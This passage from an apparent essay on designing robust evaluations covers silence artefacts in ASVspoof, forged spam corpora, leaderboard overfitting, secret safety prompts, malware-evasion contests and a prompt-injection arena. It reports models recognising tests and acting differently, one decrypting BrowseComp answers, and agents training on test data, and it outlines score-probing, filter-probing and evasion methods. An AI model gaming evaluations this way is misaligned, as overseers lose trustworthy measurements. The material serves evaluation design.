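Müller and colleagues then checked whether ordinary detectors used the clue. One detector trained on the unaltered recordings had an EER of 7.35% on the unaltered evaluation set, which rose to 35.32% when they trimmed the silence from both ends of the evaluation recordings. When they trained RawNet2, one of the organisers' baselines for 2021, on trimmed audio, its EER on the 2019 evaluation data rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Three other detectors did not improve when given the length of the silence as an extra input, presumably because they could already extract it from the audio.

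The organisers had received a similar warning two years earlier. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) found that fakes in the 2019 replay task tended to end with a longer silence than genuine recordings. This silence consisted of samples of exactly zero, and an attacker could get a fake past a detector by removing the silence. In the 2021 replay task, the organisers shortened opening and closing pauses longer than 0.3 seconds.

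The organisers had already found anomalies in replay recordings after the 2017 round, and released a corrected database, ASVspoof 2017 version 2.0. A correction like this helps later researchers, but anyone who quotes a score from that round has to say which version it refers to.

An artefact can affect research for years after the contest ends. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained classifiers on each of the 12 layers of a general-purpose speech model, using the 2019 data. Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The error rose by at least 16.7 points for one attack but fell slightly for another. They recommend that studies of this kind on the 2019 data report results both with and without silence.

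### Hidden subsets

The breakdown by source shows only that errors correlated with silence. To find out whether silence affects a detector's decisions, someone has to change the silence and nothing else. An organiser can do this during the contest with a hidden subset, by changing one property of some evaluation items, mixing them into the test and afterwards comparing scores on the altered and ordinary items.

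In 2021 the organisers gave all three tasks a subset of randomly selected recordings with the silence removed. They kept only the parts that a program detected as speech by their loudness. In the telephone and deepfake tasks, the ten best systems made many more errors on these recordings. The increase was larger for text-to-speech than for voice conversion, which keeps the pauses of the recording it starts from. In the deepfake task this subset contained only 2019 material, so the new sources cannot have caused the increase.

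The organisers used the second hidden subset to check whether simulating replay attacks on a computer, which is much cheaper than recording them in real rooms, gives reliable test results. They measured the acoustics and background noise of the rooms used in the real test, then simulated replay in those rooms with the same microphones. The ten best systems did much worse on the simulated recordings than on the real ones. Four of the ten scored above 0.99 on the main metric, where a score of 1 means that a detector is no help at all.

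This is odd, because entrants had trained on simulated replay. Liu and colleagues suspect that real recordings contained traces that helped the detectors but were missing from the simulation. After the 2019 round, by contrast, detectors generally did better on simulated replay than on real replay. An organiser therefore can't treat a simulated result as a cautious estimate, or correct it by a fixed amount.

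Editing recordings to make a hidden subset leaves artefacts. Cutting out pauses creates abrupt joins, and the program also deleted stretches of speech shorter than 50 milliseconds. Some of the extra errors may come from this damage rather than from the missing silence. A second subset with the same number of cuts in other places would help separate the two causes. Organisers also can't count on the same subset surprising entrants in the next round, who will have read about it.

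### Clues that a detector may fairly use

Removing silence may be unfair to detectors, because silence can contain real evidence, as Müller and colleagues point out. A pause in a real recording contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech generator is unlikely to imitate perfectly. They object only to the uneven length of the silence, and they recommend that organisers distribute it equally between genuine and fake recordings. Liu and colleagues also distinguish length from content. Replaying a recording doesn't change how long its pauses are, yet detectors in the replay task still did worse when the pauses were removed, so what the pauses contained may have helped.

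The earlier test for an artefact, whether a real attacker using the same method would leave the same trace, misses this one because a real attacker's text-to-speech system would also produce very little silence. The problem is in the genuine items, since genuine speech outside VCTK does not reliably begin with a long pause. An organiser should therefore also check whether real users' recordings would share the properties of the genuine items.

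Even a legitimate clue may be easy to fake. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) shows that an attacker can fool detectors by adding silence to the beginning and end of a fake recording. Organizers who want to reward the use of background noise could leave the pauses in the main test and publish a second score without them. Users of a detector would then know how much worse it could perform if attackers start editing pauses.

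### Precautions in the spam and translation contests

The spam track's organisers expected this problem from the beginning. Hardly anyone will let strangers publish their legitimate email, so the organisers had to combine legitimate mail from one source with spam from another. In 2005 they used messages that had become public during a US investigation of the energy company Enron, and added recent spam. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) describes how they altered the spam to look as if it had reached the same people through the same mail servers in the same period. They worried that a filter would detect the alterations, but the results showed no sign that any had.

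In 2006 the organisers went further by pairing each spam message with a legitimate one and rewriting the spam's header to match the legitimate message's recipient, mail server and approximate date. They also replaced names and addresses in the text. Then they ran two ordinary spam filters on the finished collection and read through the lists of words and fragments that each filter had learned to associate with spam or legitimate mail. Cormack reports that this exposed a handful of traces, including times with daylight saving errors and version numbers that did not match the server software. The organisers removed them.

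Reading the dictionaries was a good idea because it can reveal clues that nobody thought to look for, whereas a test for silence can find only that one clue. The method requires a system simple enough to read, but an organiser can train one just for this purpose.

The Chinese collection of the same year shows the limits of such cleaning. Its legitimate mail came from a mailing list and its spam from a decoy address in the same internet domain. The organisers matched the headers and removed signature files and types of formatting found in only one class. The messages were still very easy for a trial filter to classify. Either the spam was unusually obvious or some clue had survived, but the trial could not show which. The organisers kept the collection anyway, to test whether any filter was biased towards Western mail.

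In both years, the track's tests also included private collections, each containing mail delivered to one person, with no forged headers. The owners ran the filters themselves, so entrants never saw the messages. In 2005 the private and public results gave the same general impression, which is better evidence that the forgery had worked than the organisers' own inspection could be.

At WMT, the origin of the texts caused a related problem. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had matched human translators on WMT's Chinese-to-English news test from the year before. Half of the "Chinese" sentences in that test had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more literal, which makes it easier to translate back. Later that year, Antonio Toral and colleagues re-examined the claim and found that the human translators were still ahead on texts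 originally written in Chinese. From 2019, WMT's organisers built most of their test sets only from texts originally written in the source language.

Nothing in the sentences gave away the right translation, so this was not an artefact in the strict sense. But the same check exposes both problems, by splitting the scores according to where the items came from and testing whether the conclusion still holds.

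### A procedure for organisers

These contests suggest four checks, listed from least to most effort. An organiser can run the first two before any team registers.

1. Try systems that should not be able to do the task. For example, one might see only the first tenth of a second of a recording, or only the date of an email. If it does clearly better than guessing, the data contain a clue.
2. Score the items on one measured property at a time, such as length, loudness, file size or proportion of silence. Do this separately for each part of the data and each attack. The single-number network of Müller and colleagues had an EER of 31% on the 2019 development set and 15% on the evaluation set, so a check of the development set alone would have made the problem look much smaller. Then train a simple classifier and inspect what it has learned.
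3. Add a second source that supplies both genuine and hostile items, and calculate the results for every combination. If the new source supplies only one kind, the source itself becomes a clue.
4. For any clue that remains under suspicion, prepare a hidden subset without it, and a control subset with similar edits that leave it in place.

A property that separates the two classes can be valid evidence, because spam differs from legitimate mail. The organiser has to judge whether the difference would exist outside the test. If it would not, balancing the property between the classes is usually safer than deleting it, since deletion may also remove valid evidence and leave traces of its own. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* asks evaluators of AI systems to explain in their reports how they checked for effects such as shortcuts in the task or the scoring. A contest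 organiser could likewise publish the results of these checks with the data.

### AI models that recognise tests

The most troublesome clue in a safety test may be one that shows the model it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The models were asked directly, and they probably notice less when unprompted.

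Research on whether models can recognise tests has artefacts too. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, whatever the conversation was about. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. A careless mix of transcripts could change which model appears best at recognising tests.

A second line of research uses probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) questioned what such probes detect. She had a model rewrite ordinary users' requests in the style of benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. A probe trained in the usual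 way on a small Llama model labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests but none of the conversational test items, because it was detecting the format of benchmark questions.

She then trained a probe on data in which tests and real requests each came in both formats, and its false alarms on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This is the same remedy as mixing sources in a voice test. The result isn't fully conclusive, because the new probe was trained on examples of all four kinds of prompt and may have learned to recognise the collections they came from.

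Recognising a test affects safety results only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This is the closest equivalent to trimming silence from a recording, since it removes the suspected clue and measures the behaviour again. However, suppressing a feature may disturb other things in the model, just as cutting a recording may damage the speech.

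Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Its results moved in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. Some models may have failed because they misunderstood what the evaluators wanted.

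Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 also suggest a stronger reaction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that awareness of a test shaped a real choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or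 less safe.

Models' ability to recognise tests has already interfered with evaluations. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, which assesses models for outside companies, cited it as a reason it could not properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases the same model recognised BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted its answers.

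Clues in safety tests most resemble the silence clue in their origin, since both are by-products of how somebody built the test. Both also mean that a score may fail to predict behaviour elsewhere. But silence differed between genuine and fake items within the test, so anyone with the labelled data could find it. An unrealistic tone or an implausible company name may run through every item of a safety test, in which case comparing the items with each other will not reveal it. The organiser also needs material from real use to compare them with.

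Silence mainly made detectors look better than they were, but a model that recognises a test may behave better, behave worse or look up the answers. An organiser therefore can't assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

Removing the clue is also harder. Organisers can measure the length of a pause and equalise it, but nobody has a complete list of what makes a scenario look staged, and a more capable model may detect things its predecessor missed. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* therefore starts from real conversations with identifying details removed. Real material helps, but it can carry traces of whichever model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the ratings still depended on which model had written the original. Organisers can at least measure the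 problem before a contest by having a model try to tell simulated audits from real transcripts, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) does. This is a form of the first check in the procedure above.

An agent in a red-teaming contest is right to ignore an email that contains strange instructions, since a real attacker's email would contain them too. But it may instead ignore the email because the mailbox looks staged, for example because it holds only three messages, all from "Test User". Organisers can check for this by putting harmless requests in the same mailbox. If the agent becomes unusually cautious about those as well, the staging is affecting its behaviour, and a low attack success rate is weaker evidence of how it would handle a real inbox.

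## Limiting what entrants learn from their scores

Even a test set without artefacts becomes less useful as entrants use it, because every reported score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a team submits answers to 1,000 yes-or-no items and scores 51.2%. It changes its answer to item 37 and submits again. If the score rises to 51.3%, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 51.1%, the old one was. The team could recover the whole answer key by repeating this for every item. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) therefore recommends ranking entrants only on items for which no score was ever reported.

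Few teams would do this on purpose, but adaptive overfitting is usually a slower version of the same process.

### How far guessing can go

Suppose an entrant with no skill submits 100 sets of random answers to the 1,000 items. Each set gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 15.8 items. The best of the 100 sets is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it gets about 540 items right and scores 54%.

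The entrant can do better by using all 100 scores:

1. Reverse every answer in each set that scored below half. A set that was right on 49% of items is now right on 51%.
2. All 100 sets now score at least half. On average they are above it by √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. That is 12.6 items, so each set has a 51.26% chance of being right on any given item.
3. Take a majority vote on each item. On average 51.26 of the 100 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 5 votes. The average is therefore a quarter of a standard deviation above the 50 votes needed, and the majority is right about 60% of the time.

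The combined answers score about 60% on these 1,000 items and 50% on any others.

With k submissions and n items, the average number of right votes is √(2k/πn) standard deviations above half. When this is small, the expected score is close to ½ + √(k/n)/π. Here k/n is 0.1, which gives 0.5 + 0.316/3.14, or 60%. Four times as many submissions would roughly double the gain over ½. Picking the best set benefits much less from extra submissions, because its advantage grows only with √(log k).

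| Items | Random submissions | Best single set | Majority vote after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 54.7% | 69.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them. It would reach about 57% in the example, and its gain also grows with √(k/n). Rounding the scores helps little unless it is very coarse, because the attack still works if each reported score is within 1/√n of the real one, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 items.

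### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the last. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step, for example one percentage point.
2. The scoring program scores each submission on the hidden items without showing the result.
3. If the result beats the last published score by more than the step, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
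4. Otherwise the program publishes the old score again.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, the published score stays close to the score the best submission so far would get on an unlimited supply of similar items, however cleverly the entrant uses the feedback. With a suitable step, the error for k submissions and n items is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n. For 1,000 items, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this limit by about 12%, but multiplies √(k/n) by ten.

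The proof relies on how little the entrant learns about the hidden items. With a one-point step, the published score can improve only about 100 times, and the entrant sees only when each improvement came and how large it was. This limits how many different submissions the feedback could lead to, and with enough hidden items, all of them will score close to their true quality.

The guarantee doesn't give a score for every submission, and it doesn't cover artefacts or new kinds of attack. It also assumes one account per entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls.

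A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on the machine learning contest platform Kaggle. Among the top ten, only a few neighbouring places changed. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so this result shows that the Ladder would have done little harm there, but not that it would have helped. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the guarantee by adding randomness.

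### What happened in real contests

The theory describes the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined what usually happens, using 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle normally splits the test items at random into a public part, which works like a progress set, and a private part that decides the ranking. Entrants submit answers for both but see only their public scores until the contest ends. If they had overfitted to the public items, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

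In most of the 34 contests that Roelofs and colleagues examined most closely, all scored by simple accuracy, submissions did about as well on the private items as on the public ones. In a speech recognition contest, teams made 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public items, yet the top tenth of submissions did slightly better on the private items. In a contest on insurance purchases, the top submissions did about one point worse on the private items. Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, but one of these did not split its items randomly between the public and private sets, and the others had very few items or, in one case, recordings from only seven people.

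The four largest contests showed faint signs of overfitting. Gaps too large to be ordinary luck were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as one would expect if repeated scoring had some effect, but these gaps were small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

They also question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable. Their evidence can't settle this, because Kaggle already limited how often teams could submit. Overfitting was small with those limits in place, but that is weak evidence about contests without them.

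In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues studied two image recognition tests that researchers had used without limit for almost a decade. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could to collect 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

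The ranking of the models hardly changed, which suggests that this was not severe adaptive overfitting. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

Recht and colleagues think that the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, each with a different rule for how many human labellers had to agree on an image. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on one version and 2.1 points above it on another. They could not rule out that overfitting had lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, since that would leave the ranking unchanged.

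### Why honest entrants overfit so little

Blum and Hardt point out that entrants who care only about clear improvements behave much as if the organiser were using the Ladder. Entrants also tend to submit similar models that make similar mistakes, which leaves less chance variation in their scores to exploit.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the possible gain from overfitting to a reused test set is smaller when each item has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a safety test often has only two outcomes, such as the model refusing or not, so it is less protected.

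More recently, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents based on Claude develop machine learning models for eight tasks. Some agents saw a numerical score after each attempt, while others learned only whether the attempt had beaten the previous best. The second group did at least as well on fresh data, and neither group overfitted noticeably.

The researchers then gave agents the test examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on fresh data, often because the agent had trained on the test examples. The damage was far greater than when agents could see only their scores, but access to the examples may not be the only cause, because the experiment also changed the instructions and, for some tasks, shrank the test set or added wrong labels.

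Deliberate tuning can also work without such help. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites a case in which a single model tuned on the test data reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that older benchmarks worked because their rankings held up on new data even though their absolute scores did not. With language models, nobody outside the developer knows what was in the training data, so a worse model may win because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. A safety evaluator can't easily do this, because the extra training could change the behaviour under test.

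Modern benchmarks also report several scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this weakens the protection the Ladder describes. Few submissions set a record when there is one score, but many more are the best at something when there are ten scores that users can weigh as they like. Each of these submissions that is published reveals more about the test items. In the worst case, the number of items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the square root of the number of submissions.

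They tested this on saved results from four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their attack created thousands of "routers", each of which assigned every question at random to one of two models. It then combined the routers that did well into a final one. They tried two forms of feedback. In the first, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a record. In the second, the attacker saw a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every one and better on at least one.

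With the detailed feedback, the final router came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in an average of 95% of trials, compared with 49% with the single score. It never came first on the fresh items. Requiring a minimum improvement reduced these false wins, especially with the single score. On one benchmark, a margin of half a percentage point cut them from 56% to 8% with the single score, but only from 93% to 67% with the detailed feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary developers overfit in this way.

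### When the entrant needs only one success

In the reassuring studies, entrants had to raise an average over many items, usually thousands, and building a better model was easier than exploiting luck. An attacker in a red-teaming contest may need only one success, and each additional attempt makes that more likely. If an agent obeys a certain malicious instruction 1% of the time, an attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

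Unlike the guesser's 60%, that success is real, because the agent did misbehave. But it doesn't show whether the attack works 1% or 90% of the time. Organisers can measure this by rerunning each winning attack in fresh sessions, then report how often it works.

Restricting feedback also does less to stop attackers. They usually find out whether an attack worked, and Bertran and colleagues' agents searched just as well when that was all they learned. Suppose a filter blocks a 1,000-word message because of a single word. An attacker can find the word in about ten attempts by submitting half of the message, using the result to tell which half contains the word, and repeating the process with that half.

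Attackers can also overfit to the judge. If a language model judges which attacks count, entrants who see its verdicts will learn what it tends to accept, including harmless text that it misclassifies as harmful. An organiser can guard against this by awarding prizes based on a second judge's verdicts, which entrants never see during the contest.

### Submission caps and separate test sets

ASVspoof 2021 capped the number of submissions and used a separate evaluation set. The cap is the weaker precaution. The possible gain from repeated submissions grows with the square root of their number, so an organiser has to cut the cap from 100 to 25 to halve that gain. Using four times as many test items also halves it.

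A separate evaluation set protects the ranking because entrants can't work out its answers from their scores on the progress set. It can't prevent other failures, such as the artefact in the 2021 deepfake task.

Organisers still need to limit how many systems each team can enter on the evaluation set, because the best score among several will partly reflect luck. This effect is larger on smaller sets. The progress set in the 2021 telephone task had only 1,676 genuine utterances. For a detector that wrongly rejects 5% of genuine speech, chance would shift the measured rate by about half a percentage point in either direction. If a team entered ten equally good but unrelated detectors, the best would look about 0.8 points better than it was. On the evaluation set, which had 14,816 genuine utterances, the advantage would be under 0.3 points. Real teams' systems tend to share mistakes, which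 makes the advantage smaller still.

### Sending the program to the data

The spam track's private collections offered stronger protection because entrants never saw the messages. TREC entrants usually received the test data and returned their results, but for the private mail they submitted their filters as working programs with a standard interface, and the owners of the mail ran them. Cormack explains that the owners then kept the 2005 private collections in escrow, unpublished but available for testing new filters.

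Private mail was a large part of the test. The four collections of 2005 contained 318,482 messages, and the University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus* counts 92,189 of them in the public collection. In 2006 the organisers collected new mail from two of the same people. They also released that year's public messages only after entrants had submitted their filters, so nobody could tune a filter to the private or public mail.

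The table shows Cormack's results for 2006 with immediate feedback. The error measure is the same as in the spam results for 2007.

| Filter from | Public English mail | Private mail, person X | Private mail, person S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelis Assis | 0.0540% | 0.0363% | 0.1300% |
| Tufts University | 0.0602% | 0.0691% | 0.3379% |
| Jozef Stefan Institute | 0.0605% | 0.0809% | 0.1633% |
| Mitsubishi Electric (CRM114) | 0.1136% | 0.1393% | 0.2983% |
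| Humboldt University | 0.1564% | 0.2102% | 0.6225% |
| Tony Meyer | 0.2326% | 0.1328% | 0.4813% |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 0.2884% | 0.1412% | 0.5806% |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | 1.2109% | 2.5486% | 1.4311% |
| Dalhousie University | 3.1383% | 2.5035% | 4.1620% |

The filters ranked in a similar order on the public and private mail. The rank correlation between the public results and each set of private results was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order, and the same filter came first on all three sets. The error rates were less consistent. Every filter did worse on person S's mail than on the public mail, and the Tufts filter's error was more than five times as high. Entrants had not seen the public messages, so overfitting to them can't explain the difference. Person S's mail was probably harder to filter. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern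 with images, where rankings changed less on new data than scores did.

The agreement is known only because the track ran both tests, so it does not by itself justify skipping the private one. The private test does have drawbacks. Entrants must supply software that runs on someone else's computer, the mail's owners have to do the work, and outsiders can't check the answer key. Scores also reveal information, even under escrow. If developers keep testing new filters on the same private mail and see the results, they can overfit to it without reading a message.

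### Safety benchmarks with secret prompts

Safety benchmarks can keep their prompts secret for the same reason that the spam track kept its private mail secret. If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can copy the TREC arrangement by running the model on a computer that the model's developer can't access. But many leading models run only on their provider's servers, so the evaluator has to send the prompts to the company whose model it is testing.

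The provider can then record the full text of every prompt, any accompanying instructions and tool results, the model's replies, the time and the account. Even if the evaluator uses an anonymous account, hundreds of unrelated harmful requests within an hour are easy to recognise as a test. The provider normally doesn't see how the evaluator graded the replies, but it does receive the grading instructions if the evaluator uses one of its models as the judge.

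Losing the prompts to a developer matters more in a safety test than in a mathematics test, because the right behaviour is often obvious from the prompt. For example, a developer doesn't need an answer key to know how a model should respond to a request for help with a poison. A developer that keeps the prompts can also test new versions of its model on them privately, without a submission cap. This puts it in much the same position as the agents that Bertran and colleagues gave the test examples to.

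Developers might not store an evaluator's prompts or train on them, and the evaluator can ask for a contract that forbids both. But the evaluator usually can't check whether the developer complies. Test material does get into models by some route. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models (models before their final training) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

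A safer approach is to treat each prompt as used up once the evaluator has sent it to a provider. The evaluator can write all the prompts in advance, split them randomly into batches and introduce only one new batch per round. In the next round, the evaluator tests the new model on both the old batch and an unused one. If the model behaves much better on the old batch, its developer has probably trained on those prompts or similar ones. With 1,000 prompts in each batch and a failure rate of about 20%, chance alone will rarely produce a difference of more than 3.5 percentage points. With 100 prompts in each, it could produce a difference of 11 points, so an evaluator with a small secret benchmark can detect only severe leaks.

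Giving developers a breakdown of their results by type of harm helps them fix problems, but Allouah and Duchi's results suggest that it also makes a reused test easier to overfit. Evaluators can withhold the breakdown while a batch of prompts is in use, reporting only an overall result, and release it with the prompts once the batch is retired.

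## Running live attackers against defences

Keeping test items secret stops entrants from learning them, but recorded attacks still don't change when a defence blocks them. A score on these attacks therefore can't show how long the defence would last once somebody started trying to break it.

### What recorded spam could show

The TREC track used only recorded spam, but there is a good case that its results were still useful. Real spammers had written the messages to get past the filters of the day, so the collections contained many of the tricks that worked. Spammers had another year to adapt between the 2005 and 2006 rounds, yet the new spam was no harder to catch. Anyone choosing between two ways of building a filter could reasonably have relied on the rankings.

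The error rates deserve less trust. Spammers adapt to the filters that big mail providers run, and few can have considered the research prototypes in the contest. An error rate of one in 10,000 therefore measured how well a prototype did against people who were trying to beat other software. If a large provider had adopted the prototype, spammers would have started testing messages on it.

In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek estimated how much it helps spammers to test messages against a filter. They took spam that two kinds of statistical filter had blocked and added words typical of legitimate mail. Without access to the filter, a spammer had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30. TREC's filters would probably have learned to block some of this spam again, since they learned from corrected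 messages, but the contest had no live attackers to test this.

A later contest addressed part of the objection. The 2008 call for participation from CEAS, the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam, offered two tasks. One reused TREC's test software on private mail. In the other, the "live challenge", filters handled email as it arrived over ordinary mail protocols. Entrants couldn't tune their filters on mail that hadn't been sent yet, and a live filter can use information that a recording loses, such as whether the sending server is on a blocklist at that moment. But the spammers had no way of learning what the competing filters decided, so they still couldn't adapt their spam in response.

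### MLSEC, round by round

In MLSEC, entrants attacked the defences themselves. For the 2019 round, the organisers supplied 50 malicious Windows programs and three machine-learning detectors, which entrants could download and take apart. Entrants had to alter each program so that the detectors classified it as harmless but it still worked. They earned a point for each detector that each program evaded, for a maximum of 150. Several entrants beat all three detectors. They could test as many versions as they liked on their own computers before submitting anything, so the result is a poor measure of how much effort they needed.

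In 2020 the organisers added a defender track. According to CUJO AI, defenders had from 15 June to 23 July to submit working detectors, and attackers had about six weeks from 6 August. Attackers targeted the two valid submissions and one open detector. They could send files to the two submitted detectors, which were secret, and see the verdicts, but couldn't inspect the detectors themselves.

Ties went to the attacker who had used fewer queries. Entrants reacted by submitting more slowly and, it seemed to the organisers, more cautiously. Together they had files checked only 5,654 times. Five people got working malware past at least one detector.

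To check that altered files still worked, the organisers ran each one in a sandbox and looked for traces of the original's malicious behaviour. They therefore chose programs that left the same traces every time they ran. They also chose only programs that all three detectors caught in their original form, since an attacker could otherwise have scored without changing the file.

The check failed for the last five days of the competition. While fixing a small fault, one of the organisers introduced another that made the system accept every file as working, even if it crashed. Ryan Reeves took the lead in the closing hours, and the organisers declared him the winner. They noticed the mistake only when they read the account of his methods that the rules required. First place then went to Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, who had reached the maximum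 score on 6 September. An organiser could catch this kind of fault within hours by regularly submitting a file known to be broken and checking that the system rejects it.

Ceschin and Botacin had also built one of the two secret detectors, so only one of the three targets was secret to them. In its account, CUJO AI half-jokingly advises future attackers to also enter the defender track. A stricter organiser would exclude a team's own detector from that team's attack score.

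A team led by Konrad Rieck at the Technical University of Braunschweig won the defender track with a system that combined several different methods:

- It looked for material in parts of a file that Windows ignores when it runs the program. Attackers can change these parts freely without breaking anything.
- It used several classifiers that examined different properties of the file, so a change that fooled one might not fool the others.
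- It compared each new file with malware it had already caught, because an attacker who is searching for a way through tends to submit many similar versions.

Each method makes up for a weakness in another. For example, comparing a file with earlier ones does not stop an attacker who succeeds on the first try, but using several classifiers makes that success less likely. However, each added detector can raise false alarms of its own.

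Ceschin and Botacin's maximum score means that all their files got past all three detectors, including the winning defence from Braunschweig. With only two entries and five successful attackers, the defender track is weak evidence that variety is the best approach, though there are sound reasons to expect it to help.

The attacks were also tailored to the detectors they targeted. CUJO AI's author uploaded ten of the original programs to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus scanners. On average, 79% of the scanners detected the originals and 62% detected the winners' altered versions. Simply adding junk data reduced detection to 65%, and wrapping the programs with ordinary packaging software reduced it to 53%. This was an informal trial on ten files, but it suggests that an attack that wins against three particular detectors may be no better against others than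 a trick that takes a few minutes.

The 2021 round again put defenders first and attackers second, and added a separate phishing track. Entrants altered fraudulent web pages to evade detectors, and each altered page had to look the same in a browser as the original. This is easier to check than whether malware still works, because it only requires comparing two images.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

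The first round of Gray Swan's Arena contest on indirect prompt injection, in late 2025, was far larger. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The contest lasted three weeks and had $40,000 in prizes. It began with a pilot wave of four scenarios, which the reported success rates exclude, followed by two main waves with the other 37.

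In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task for a user, such as sorting email or fixing a bug. The attacker controlled one thing the agent would read next, such as a product review or a comment in a file. The attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep the user from noticing anything wrong in the agent's reply. Most earlier benchmarks ignored this second condition, which matters because few users read the full record of what an agent did.

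Attackers saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger, though they didn't see full descriptions of the agent's tools. They could watch how an agent responded, revise the attack, and ask for a verdict only when they thought it had worked.

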